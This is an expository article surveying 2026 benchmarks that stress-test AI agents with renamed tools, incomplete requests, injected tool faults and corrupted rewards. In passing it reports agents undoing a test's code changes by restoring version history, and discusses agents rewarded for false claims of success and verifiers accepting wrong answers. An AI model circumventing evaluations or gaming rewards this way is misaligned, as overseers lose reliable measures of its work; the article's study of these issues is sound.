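Tool names make a cleaner test, because a tester can change them without changing the question. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines trajectory fine-tuning, which trains a model on recordings of a stronger model doing similar tasks. Gu and colleagues renamed the actions in 16 environments from two benchmark collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. Each action kept a full description, so an agent that read the instructions could still work out what to do.

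Some of these agents had apparently learned the action names. AgentLM-14b, trained on AgentBench recordings, scored 61.2 in a simulated online shop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5. In one run on AgentGym's version of the shop, a trained agent tried to "click", received a message to use "press" instead, and tried to "click" again.

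Training on recordings does not always have this effect. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on AgentGym recordings, which raised its score in the shop from 9.6 to 88.9. The model still scored 84.0 with synonyms and 81.8 with symbols. Models without this training can also lose most of their score. GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in AgentBench's version of the shop when symbols replaced the names.

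Gu and colleagues measured agents' preference for the old names by offering both names for every action and counting which ones the agents used. For each task, they added one to both counts and divided the old-name count by the new-name count, then took the geometric mean of these ratios across tasks. A result of 1 means no preference, and a higher result means a preference for the old names. AgentLM-70b's ratio was 9.9 on household tasks, where renaming lowered its success rate only from 50% to 45% (synonyms) and 35% (symbols). In the shop its ratio was 0.93, so it had no preference for the old names, yet renaming cut its score there from 50.2 to 2.3 and then to zero. A simple preference for familiar names therefore can't explain the largest drops.

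Code offers better evidence that two versions are equivalent, because a tester can run both. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote software projects before asking agents to fix a bug in them. Their 14 transformations include swapping the branches of an if-statement, renaming local variables and inserting code that never runs. Some of the inserted code contains a keyword from the bug report, so an agent that searches for the keyword will find decoys. To check that the transformations preserved behaviour, the researchers applied each one throughout three projects and ran almost 43,000 tests, none of which changed its result.

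They then tested four models in two harnesses on 54 bug-fixing tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration attempted the original version of a task 20 times and 20 newly generated altered versions once each. This gives a more precise estimate of the success rate on altered versions than trying four versions five times each. If a tester splits *R* runs into *K* runs per version, the variance of the estimate is (*K*σ² + ν)/*R*, where σ² is the variation in difficulty between versions and ν is the average run-to-run variation on a single version. The variance is therefore smallest when *K* is 1.

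The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by at most 6.7 percentage points. In six, the drop was larger than run-to-run variation could easily explain. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 comparisons. The drops were concentrated in a few tasks, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop. Costs rose more consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in all eight configurations.

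When the code contained too many decoys, agents often noticed and restored the original from the project's version history, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. Even with the limit, at least one agent found the changes in the latest commit, reversed them, and did the rest of the task on clean code.

### Missing information and the decision to ask

An agent should not carry on as usual when a request lacks something essential. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete requests by deleting details from the tasks of three benchmarks. They ran agents on each request several times to see how much the missing detail mattered. They labelled a request "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves. They discarded edits that created a different but complete task. For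 example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request for all users.

Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 incomplete requests based on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. The model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of them, compared with 100% of the complete originals. When it could question a simulated user, it succeeded on 78%. The drop from 100% to 47% was largely a result of the study's design, because the researchers kept only tasks that the model had solved and chose outcome-critical edits for half of the sample. The recovery to 78% is more informative, because the agent had to notice that something was missing and ask about it.

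Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, score an agent's clarifying questions separately from its performance on the task. They put three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For instance, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Many gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the database task descriptions and could not explore the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

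Their measure, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that address a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking). It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, has 80% recall and 8% precision, for a score of 14.5%.

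Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had full information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for the missing details. The drop is steep partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of single attempts and have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 27% of the gaps, and its success rate fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards based on Ask-F1, and the model then asked better questions and completed more tasks.

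When an agent asks a question also matters, because learning the right travel date is less useful once it has booked the wrong flight. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that existing methods for deciding whether to ask generally treat an answer as equally valuable at any point in a task.

An agent can cope well with incomplete requests but be bad at asking about them, so which of two agents does better can depend on whether a user is available to answer questions. Pu and colleagues tested agents on incomplete versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks. Without a user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 79% and GPT-5.2 on 69%. With a user, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs and its success rate rose to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

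AgentPerturb's averages combine the two abilities, since four of its 12 combinations remove information and the other eight don't. On Toolathlon, missing user information did by far the most damage. A developer who saw only the 26.4% average might train the agent to carry on despite oddities in a request, which could make it even less likely to ask for a missing date.

The opposite mistake is to reward questions without counting the unnecessary ones. An agent that asks about every detail would do well on incomplete requests but tire its users on complete ones, so a test needs both kinds of request. The right number of questions also depends on how busy the user is. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was sitting there waiting to help, and 124 when they told it that the user was a busy executive.

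## Experiments that make tools fail or return wrong data

An agent can ask a customer to clarify a vague request, but it has fewer ways to recover when a reservation lookup fails or returns a false record, because tools are usually its only access to the database. Researchers inject tool faults to see whether the agent tries again, looks elsewhere, notices that a result is wrong or gives up.

### Ten kinds of noise

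Wang and colleagues presented AgentNoiseBench at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They add five kinds of noise to users' messages and five to tool results. In their example, an airline customer asks how many suitcases they can bring, and the agent looks up an economy reservation from Chicago to Philadelphia with one bag on it.

| Source | Kind of noise | What changes in the suitcase example |
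|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous request | The customer no longer mentions the reservation |
| User | Inconsistent request | The customer thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant information | The customer asks the same question twice |
| User | Topic drift | The customer also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The customer asks whether one bag over the limit would be all right |
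| Tool | Execution failure | The lookup returns error 503, "Service unavailable" |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Wrong facts | The record shows a first-class ticket and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading content | A note claims that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant information | The record includes log numbers and extra timestamps |

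Only the 503 error is visibly a failure, and an agent that receives it should try again. The first-class record looks normal, so the agent would have to check another source to catch the mistake, for example by asking the customer which cabin they booked.

A language model writes this noise while the agent works, following a prompt tuned against one reference agent. If G(*x*; θ) is the corrupted version of a message or tool result *x* under the prompt θ, Wang and colleagues choose the prompt θ* as follows:

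θ* = arg max L(A_ref, G(*x*; θ)), subject to G(*x*; θ) being solvable

Here L is the reference agent's loss of performance. (The paper counts 24 models. Its main table has 25 rows, and several models appear twice, with and without a reasoning mode.)

Using the same θ* for every agent keeps the instructions constant, but agents that make different tool calls will still read different noise, because the noise-writing model corrupts whatever each agent's tools return.

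The solvability condition is also harder to satisfy than it appears from the formula. An agent that sees only the false first-class record can't work out the true baggage allowance. The task is solvable only if a second lookup returns the true record or the customer can correct the mistake. Whether the task is solvable therefore depends on how long the corruption lasts, which a test of one corrupted result can't determine.

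Tuning the noise against one reference agent could be unfair in two ways. It could penalize that agent, because the search targets its weaknesses. It could also favour agents that resemble the reference, because the search doesn't select for noise that the reference handles well, even if that noise would mislead other agents.

The paper gives OpenAI's o3 as its example of a reference agent, and this does not seem to have put o3 at a disadvantage. On τ²-bench, o3 kept 81% of its clean score under tool noise, the highest share of any agent in the study, compared with an average of 66%. However, o3 may look robust partly because the search passed over faults that are difficult only for other agents. Repeating the search with several reference agents would show whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

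### When a correct answer is not enough

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of success. A run passes only if its final result is correct and every step was valid, meaning consistent with the task's requirements. They score each step and the final result as zero or one, then multiply the scores.

This rule catches an agent that trusts a false record and reaches the right answer by luck. But it also fails an agent that follows a false record for one step, then notices and repairs the mistake, as a good agent should. Long tasks are affected most. If each step has a 98% chance of being valid, only 67% of 20-step runs will pass. The paper describes its main scores as average success rates over four runs per task and doesn't mention the step check, so readers can't tell whether those scores count repaired mistakes against an agent.

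| Agent | τ²-bench: clean | User noise | Tool noise | VitaBench: clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average of all 25 rows | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a language model can use general knowledge to repair a clumsy request but can't guess the contents of a missing record. The τ²-bench results fit this explanation, but on VitaBench, which includes delivery and in-store services, the two kinds of noise did almost equal damage. The difference may therefore depend on the tasks, or on how severe the model that wrote the noise made each kind. The study has no common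 scale for comparing the severity of a confusing message with that of a missing record.

The paper's claim about reasoning models has weaker support. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models were less robust than others in most settings, and often treated noise as a clue and built an elaborate argument around it. But in their main table, five of the seven models tested with and without reasoning kept a larger share of their τ²-bench score under tool noise when reasoning was on. Sonnet 4.5 kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. Reasoning models as a group did worse only on the search tasks, where they kept 78% of their score and the other models kept 82%.

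For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more damage than noise near the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues speculate that agents are cautious at first and have few choices left by the end, but in the middle they commit to decisions based on whatever they have read. If so, Zhou and colleagues' results may understate the harm that the same faults would do later in a task, because their test always introduces them at the first tool call.

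The breakdown by kind of noise is hard to trust. Wang and colleagues describe tool failures as the most damaging tool noise, with an average score of 0.31, and contradictions as the most damaging user noise. Yet in their shop tasks, ambiguity did more harm than contradiction in all 17 model configurations. In the airline tables, each of the seven reasoning models has the same score for ambiguous requests as for misleading tool results, the same score for contradictory requests as for tool failures, and the same score for both kinds of redundancy. These matches look like copying errors. The tables also list two different scores for o3 on the delivery tasks without noise, 39.0% and 53.7%.

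The samples are also small. Wang and colleagues used a quarter of the tasks from each τ²-bench domain, which leaves about a dozen airline tasks, each run four times. The overall loss from tool noise is probably real despite these problems, because it is large and appears in every τ²-bench and VitaBench result, but a ranking of the ten kinds of noise would be unreliable.

### Fixed tools and single calls

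An agent may give a wrong final answer because it picked the wrong tool, filled in the wrong arguments or misread a correct result, and the answer alone doesn't show which happened. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tries to separate these causes by perturbing one stage of a tool call at a time.

They wrote 40 small tools for jobs such as checking the weather, drafting emails and querying databases, and used 16 of them in the main experiment. Each tool always returns the same result for the same arguments. In one task, the user wants to get from a hotel to an expo by metro, and the route tool always returns 9 kilometres and 22 minutes. So if the agent's answer changes, the cause can't be a change in the underlying service, as it could be with a live map service.

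Fixed tools also take less time to run. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentCE-Bench* that interaction with the environment, including the simulated user, takes about 41% of the evaluation time on τ²-bench. In their own benchmark, every tool call returns data from stored files. The agent fills gaps in a schedule, such as a university timetable, and the tester can vary the number of gaps separately from the number of decoys (options that look acceptable but make the whole schedule break a rule).

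That separation would be useful in a fault test, but agents would still have unequal exposure to faults because they take different numbers of steps. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 13 models, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 175 steps per task and MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 454.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing one tool call at a time. They define 14 types of perturbation at three levels of severity and group them into four families. Running seven models on 48 tasks per family produced 15,456 outputs, including the clean runs.

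| Condition | What changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| User intent | The wording or completeness of the request | 77.3% |
| Runtime | Error messages, or conflicting reports of what happened | 68.8% |
| Tool output | The returned data | 45.5% |

Corrupted output was the hardest family for all seven models, with scores ranging from 31.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 56.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also solved only 75% of the clean tasks in that family, so its drop was 43 points. Using its average clean score of 92.7% would exaggerate the drop to 61 points.

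These figures measure how well an agent interprets a bad result, but not how well it recovers, because the agent cannot call the tool again. In the metro task, an agent that receives a record with no distance would normally repeat the request. Here it has to give the original answer using the damaged record and whatever else it has already seen.

Recovering the original result may sometimes be impossible. Agents succeeded in 14.2% of tasks with missing evidence, the lowest rate for any of the 14 perturbations. Zheng and colleagues asked a human annotator whether the answer could still be recovered from the tool's reply alone. The annotator said "yes" or "partly" for all 20 mild cases, 14 of 20 medium ones and seven of 20 severe ones. In the other 13 severe cases, the best response may have been to say that the data was missing, but the scoring rule requires the original result.

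Zheng and colleagues argue that the low scores can't simply reflect impossible tasks, since the annotator judged 68% of all cases at least partly recoverable. Their argument holds for the mild cases, but a partly recoverable answer still earns nothing under their pass-or-fail scoring. Removing the missing-evidence tasks would raise the family average from 45.5% to about 56%, still the lowest of the four families. Agents also succeeded only 46% of the time when the tool returned its data in a different structure, such as with renamed fields or in a new order.

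The runtime tests score an agent's diagnosis of a failure separately from its final answer. Models were right 94.9% of the time about whether a failed call was worth retrying and 91.7% of the time about the type of failure, but their final result was right only 73.8% of the time. An agent can recognize a temporary fault and still choose the wrong data from a mixture of old and new attempts. Severe runtime faults were sometimes easier than milder ones, because an outright failure is easier to classify than a stale result mixed with a partial one.

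### Tracing a failure to its source

The visible error in a failed tool call often results from an earlier error. If an agent picks the travel-time tool instead of the route tool, its arguments may also look wrong. Zheng and colleagues' scoring program traces the visible error back to the earliest stage that could have caused it.

A small experiment suggests that such diagnoses are useful. The program attributed many failures under altered tool names to choosing the wrong tool. When Zheng and colleagues listed a clear alias beside each altered name, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 21 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. On the user-intent tasks, the program again attributed failures to tool choice, but this time they tried a mismatched remedy. They prompted the model to reason more carefully about its arguments, and its score stayed at 21 out of 30.

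In a check of 98 failures, correcting the stage that the program identified as the cause would have fixed 71, but none of the 22 cases with several independent errors. The method works best when a failure has a single origin, which is less likely when faults are combined.

### Why combined faults are hard to predict

Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of faults. At medium severity, agents succeeded in 44.8% of tasks when both faults were present, compared with 62.1% when only the more damaging fault of each pair was present. At high severity, the figures were 20.0% and 29.2%. They conclude that single-fault results can't predict the effect of a combination.

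A fall below the weaker single score isn't enough to show this, because an agent facing two unrelated faults has to cope with both. Their published averages imply that success with the less damaging fault alone was about 89% at medium severity and 72% at high severity. If the faults acted independently, success with both would be roughly 0.62 × 0.89 = 55% at medium severity and 0.29 × 0.72 = 21% at high severity. Actual success was ten points below this estimate at medium severity and about equal to it at high severity. This is only a rough check, because averages can hide differences between models and between pairs of faults.

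The differences between pairs are stronger evidence. Competing results combined badly with both confusingly similar tools and contradictory requests. One plausible reason is that a tool's output normally helps an agent notice that it chose the wrong tool or misunderstood the user, and competing results hide that clue. By contrast, at high severity, agents did 11.4 points better with vague tool descriptions and a distracting request together than with the more damaging of the two alone.

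The extra fault probably didn't help. Zheng and colleagues offer several explanations, including that scores were already near the bottom and that the combined tasks used particular versions of each perturbation, while the single-fault scores averaged over more versions. There were also only 16 tasks for each model, fault pair and severity. A tester who expects two faults to occur together should test them together, because a simple rule for combining the separate scores may give a result that is too high or too low.

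### Retry, switch or stop

An agent that can keep working after a fault has to choose what to do next. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, create episodes that call for one of three responses:

- **Retry:** the original tool still works, although individual calls may fail.
- **Switch:** one tool is blocked for the whole episode, but another route leads to the same information. An agent that can't look up a product by its number can search for it by name.
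- **Stop:** every route is blocked, so the agent should hand the problem over to a person.

Ordinary random faults, such as those in Gupta's fault profiles, make these choices hard to judge. If a product lookup times out and the agent tries again, whether that decision looks wise or foolish depends on whether the next random draw brings another timeout.

Chen and colleagues decide before the episode begins whether a route to the answer is open. A blocked tool fails however many times the agent calls it, so the agent can't get lucky by retrying. An agent that never looks for an alternative will fail even though another route is available, so the tester can connect the outcome more closely to the agent's choice.

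Some luck remains, because every call to an unblocked tool has a 40% chance of a fault. An episode can have at most five of these random faults, and at most two in a row on the same tool, so a third consecutive attempt always goes through. These limits prevent a long run of bad luck, but they also let an agent get past any random timeout with the crude rule of trying three times.

Chen and colleagues inject nine types of fault. Six are explicit, such as timeouts, server errors and denied access. The other three are silent: missing data, out-of-date data and values that are wrong by 10–25%. When an explicit fault occurs, the tool never runs, so an agent that retries can't cancel an order twice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't simulate calls that take effect before failing.

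They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks from τ²-bench, extended versions of its shop and airline tasks, and BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. Success fell by 1.8 to 46.7 points in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The exception was Qwen3-8B on a set of 50 airline tasks, where it solved three more with faults than without. Differences of about five to seven points could be noise on the smaller sets, but noise would not shift nearly every result in the same direction.

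Models that score about the same with working tools can score very differently when the tools have faults. On one set of 473 shop tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 71.9% with working tools, and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 72.7%. With faults, the large model scored 58.8% and the small one 25.2%, the largest drop. On a separate set of shop tasks, faults shortened the small model's average episode from 11.9 steps to 10.3. Working around the faults would probably take more steps, so the model may have been giving up early.

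A 40% fault rate is far higher than most users would tolerate, and Chen and colleagues say it isn't an estimate of how often real services fail. They therefore repeated the small model's test with fewer faults.

| Share of calls with a random fault | Success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64.3% |
| 5% | 53.2% |
| 10% | 49.0% |
| 20% | 35.3% |
| 40% | 21.6% |

Even a 5% fault rate lowered its score by 11 points, so the losses aren't confined to extreme conditions. All seven models have open weights and newer models have overtaken them, so these figures are a poor guide to how today's leading agents would do.

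Giving the small model alternative tools raised its success under faults from 20.1% to 31.9%. But the main results combine episodes that require retrying with episodes that require switching tools, so they don't show which decision the models get wrong more often. They also don't show whether agents stop when a task is impossible. Chen and colleagues used the impossible episodes only in training because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for correctly abandoning a task, so an agent that admits it can't process a refund would score zero, the same as one that invents a successful refund.

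### Handling an error and doubting a result

Chen and colleagues found that explicit faults did more harm than silent ones, which seems to contradict ToolRobustBench. The two benchmarks score different things. Zheng and colleagues ask the agent to report the tool's result, so a corrupted value directly damages the answer. In τ²-bench, success depends largely on the final state of the database. A silent fault in Bench2Robust changes only the tool's reply, so a cancelled order is still cancelled, and a wrong price matters only if the agent uses it, but a timeout prevents the action.

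Chen and colleagues also tested whether written advice would help the small model without further training. The advice included a list of alternative tools, estimates of how often past episodes had recovered from each error, and rules such as retrying a failed tool at least once. It raised overall success under faults from 20.1% to 36.9%, but its effect depended on the type of fault.

| Fault | Type | No advice | With advice |
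|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Explicit | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| Server error | Explicit | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| Access denied | Explicit | 13.5% | 25.9% |
| Missing data | Silent | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Out-of-date data | Silent | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Wrong values | Silent | 33.8% | 29.2% |

An episode can contain several types of fault, so the rows probably overlap, but the pattern still makes sense. The rule "Retry a failed tool" helps when the agent sees a timeout, but a wrong price gives the agent no reason to apply it. Another rule is to confirm every important detail from the tools' responses before making an irreversible change. This is normally sensible, but it could make the agent trust a false response more.

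After an explicit fault, the agent therefore mainly needs to decide well what to do next. It has to judge whether the problem is temporary and whether the first attempt took effect, limit its retries, look for another way to complete the task, and tell the user if there is none.

To recover from a silent fault, an agent must first suspect that the data is wrong. It can look for values that conflict with the conversation, compare two sources or reread a record after changing it. Calling the same tool twice works in Bench2Robust because each reply has a separate chance of being corrupted. If a real service returned the same out-of-date copy every time, a second call would not expose the fault, and the agent would need a different source.

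Checking every tool result would be wasteful, since most are correct. An airline agent can accept a slightly outdated list of flights while the customer is still choosing, because trying to book an unavailable flight will probably cause an error. It has much more reason to double-check a change it has just made to the reservation.

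## Experiments that corrupt rewards and other signals of success

An agent with a clear request and working tools can still go wrong if it gets false feedback about how well it is doing. Researchers use "reward perturbation" for several kinds of bad feedback, which reach an agent at different times. Suppose an airline is training an agent to change flights, and the program that grades its attempts sometimes counts a failed change as a success. After training, the agent has to choose between two tools, and the name of one falsely suggests that it is faster. Later, an engineer asks an agent to repair the booking software, and one of the tests it has to pass checks for the wrong date.

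| What is wrong | How it affects the agent | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | A learning algorithm uses it to adjust the agent's behaviour | Training |
| A claim about a tool's cost or speed | The agent reads it when choosing a tool | Use of the finished agent |
| A visible test or grader | The agent uses it to decide whether its work is done | Use of the finished agent, and training if the test also sets the reward |

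Only the faulty reward is purely a training problem. Most of the experiments on language-model agents test finished models and leave their training alone.

### Correcting a reward that is sometimes wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and a learning algorithm makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, study what happens when random errors replace some rewards with others. They describe the errors with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of observing each possible reward for each true reward.

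For a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the matrix needs only two error rates. Let *p* be the probability that a success appears as a 0, and *q* the probability that a failure appears as a 1. Wang, Liu and Li replace the observed rewards as follows:

- An observed 1 becomes (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p* − *q*).
- An observed 0 becomes −*q* / (1 − *p* − *q*).

If 20% of 1s flip to 0 and 20% of 0s flip to 1, the correction changes an observed 1 to 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and an observed 0 to −0.2/0.6, or about −0.33. A true success appears as a 1 in 80% of cases, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. A true failure averages 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The correction restores the true averages, although every individual corrected reward still differs from the true reward.

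The correction is necessary because an agent that receives a reward at every step could otherwise collect false rewards by taking more steps. Uncorrected rewards average 0.8 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, so success still looks better on any single step. Suppose the agent can finish a task in one step for a true reward of 1, or wander for ten steps that each have a true reward of 0. The uncorrected rewards total 0.8 on average for finishing and 2 for wandering, so the agent learns to wander. With the correction, the average totals are 1 and 0.

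The correction makes learning slower. The corrected reward for a success is sometimes 1.33 and sometimes −0.33, so the algorithm needs more attempts to estimate the average. Wang, Liu and Li prove that, for one simple learning algorithm, the upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *p* − *q*)². The bound rises by a factor of about 2.8 when 20% of rewards flip in each direction, and by a factor of 25 when 40% do. At 50%, the observed reward contains no information about the true reward, and the bound becomes infinite.

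The error rates are usually unknown. Wang, Liu and Li estimate them by observing the reward for the same situation and action many times, which works only if the true reward is the same each time. In their tests on five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. Some agents did better than agents trained on the true rewards. The researchers guess that the remaining noise made those agents explore more.

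Rewards with many possible values need a larger matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) divides the range of rewards into equal intervals and uses a matrix to give the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. With five intervals between 0 and 10, for example, a reward of 7.3 falls in the fourth interval and might be moved to the first. Such errors can give a worse course of action the highest average reward, even if the perturbed rewards remain continuous.

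### Reward noise in simulated robots

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of faults for reinforcement learning, with more than 60 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics. A tester can disturb what the agent observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment, and can choose how often. For example, the tester can add random noise from a bell curve to the reward, or let an adversary choose the change.

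Gu, Shi and colleagues used PPO to train HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, while adding noise to its rewards. They suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance in a clean environment. They also disturbed the rewards of two multi-agent learning algorithms. Performance fell, but less when only some of the agents received disturbed rewards. In a walking task with safety limits, they added noise to the safety cost that the robot observed. The CRPO algorithm quickly got worse, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it.

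These results don't show that agents generally learn reliably from corrupted rewards. The noise in the safety-cost experiment averaged zero, so it made individual readings less accurate without favouring one behaviour over another. The effect of noise also depends on how large it is compared with the difference in reward between good and bad steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 hardly matters if that difference is five points, but it matters a lot if the difference is 0.05.

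Gu, Shi and colleagues distinguish faults present during training from faults that appear only in testing. Altered rewards can affect the robot only while it is learning, because in their formal model it chooses its action from the observed state alone. Once it has stopped learning, a tester can replace every reward with a random number without changing its behavior. Their description of the HalfCheetah experiment is confusing on this point. The text says that one graph shows how a trained robot copes with altered rewards, which would not be a meaningful test. The caption describes a meaningful one, in which the robot trained with altered rewards and was then tested without them.

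### Noisy marking of language models

Language models can also learn by reinforcement. A program called a verifier marks each answer, for example by checking a final number or running code, and this mark is the reward. A verifier might reject a correct answer because of its format, or accept a wrong one because its tests miss a bug. The rates of these two errors are again *p* and *q*. For a verifier that rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the formula changes the reward to 1.46 for an accepted answer and −0.08 for a rejected one.

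This correction does not change the training signal under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. These steps cancel the correction, which only shifts and rescales a pass-or-fail reward.

Noise can still lead GRPO to reinforce wrong answers in an individual group. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a hard question. A perfect verifier rejects all four, so GRPO doesn't favor any of them. A verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept at least one of the four about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and GRPO will then usually reinforce a wrong answer. If every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, these errors waste training time but tend to cancel out over many rounds. They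 don't cancel out if the verifier keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

If the airline's marking program gave full credit whenever the agent wrote "your flight has been changed", without checking the database, running the same conversation again would produce the same false reward. An estimate of the reward's noise based on these identical results would be zero.

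The error rate also depends on what the agent does. If one conversation in 100 ends with a false claim of success that the marking program accepts, the program is wrong 1% of the time. But training rewards the false claim, so the agent makes it more often and the error rate rises. Measuring the error rate before training would give little warning of this.

Everitt and colleagues call this broader problem a corrupt reward channel, because the agent sees only a reward that may differ from the true one. Their main negative result, as summarized by Wang, Liu and Li, is a 2017 "no free lunch" theorem that every agent can be misled if nothing is assumed about how the reward is corrupted. In the flight example, an airline that cares about changed flights and one that cares only about reassuring messages could produce identical rewards, so the agent could not tell from the rewards alone which airline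 it works for.

Wang, Liu and Li avoid this result by assuming that errors are random and follow a fixed table. This is reasonable for a noisy sensor, but not for a marking program with a loophole. To find the loophole, the airline needs another source of information, such as a person who compares a sample of successful conversations with the database. Adding random noise to the rewards and watching the agent recover would not test for this problem.

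### AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench, by Zhou and colleagues, has a category called "reward" with six perturbations. These alter tool names and descriptions, and in some cases the user's request, but none of them changes a reward.

The benchmark starts with 199 tasks from five existing tool-use benchmarks. Most of them ask for a single correct tool call. Zhou and colleagues apply 22 types of perturbation wherever they fit, which produces 3,522 perturbed tasks. They test 20 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and OpenAI's o4-mini.

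| Category | Types | What changes | Average drop across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typos, or new wording for requests and descriptions | 2.7 points |
| Action | 6 | Extra tools with the same name or a similar purpose | 15.0 points |
| Transition | 6 | An error message replaces the first tool result | 29.3 points |
| "Reward" | 6 | Names and descriptions that suggest a tool's cost or speed | 40.8 points |

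Every model lost less than five points on average across the observation perturbations, but typos had a larger effect. They lowered scores by 7.7 points on average, compared with about two points for a paraphrased request and less than one for reworded descriptions. Some of the typos may have damaged the task itself. The model that wrote them was supposed to leave names alone, but in one hospital booking it misspelled both the patient's and the doctor's name. An agent that copied the misspelled names could then fail an exact check of its tool call.

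### What the 41-point drop measures

One "reward" task asks the agent to add a lunch to a calendar. The perturbed version adds "Please use a cost-effective option" to the request and puts `AddAgenda_1` beside the original `AddAgenda`. Zhou and colleagues found that models most often failed these tasks by choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency, even though its description listed a higher cost. The agent could have avoided this mistake by reading the description, so the tasks are a useful test of how agents choose between tools, but they include no bad feedback for agents to respond to.

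Two of the six types are much less fair. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", the clean task has a suitable tool called `country_info.capital`. The perturbed version keeps that tool but adds another called `cou_info.cap` and gives credit only for calling the new one, even though calling the original was correct in the clean task. An agent could reasonably prefer a clearly named tool that does what the user asked, but Zhou and colleagues blame the model for relying on names and not consulting the descriptions.

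These two abbreviation types cause an average drop of about 55 points. Excluding them reduces the average drop for the category from 41 points to 31, and o4-mini's drop from 33 to 13. Most of o4-mini's apparent weakness therefore comes from the two types with the questionable answer key.

The size of the remaining drop is also uncertain, because the clean and "reward" scores come from different sets of tasks. ToolEyes, one of the five source benchmarks, supplies 51 of the 199 clean tasks but none of the "reward" tasks, so some of the drop could come from a difference in difficulty. The tests with duplicate tool names also leave out ToolEyes, which could help explain why MUA-RL-32B seemed to improve slightly when it had extra tools.

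### Which errors were hardest

The transition tests use all 199 tasks, so they don't have this mismatch. Their average drop is 29 points, but the drop for each error, averaged across all 21 models, varies widely.

| Error message | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49.0 points |
| Too many requests | 43.4 points |
| Response doesn't match the expected format | 30.5 points |
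| Server error | 23.3 points |
| Timeout | 15.0 points |
| Unreadable response | 14.3 points |

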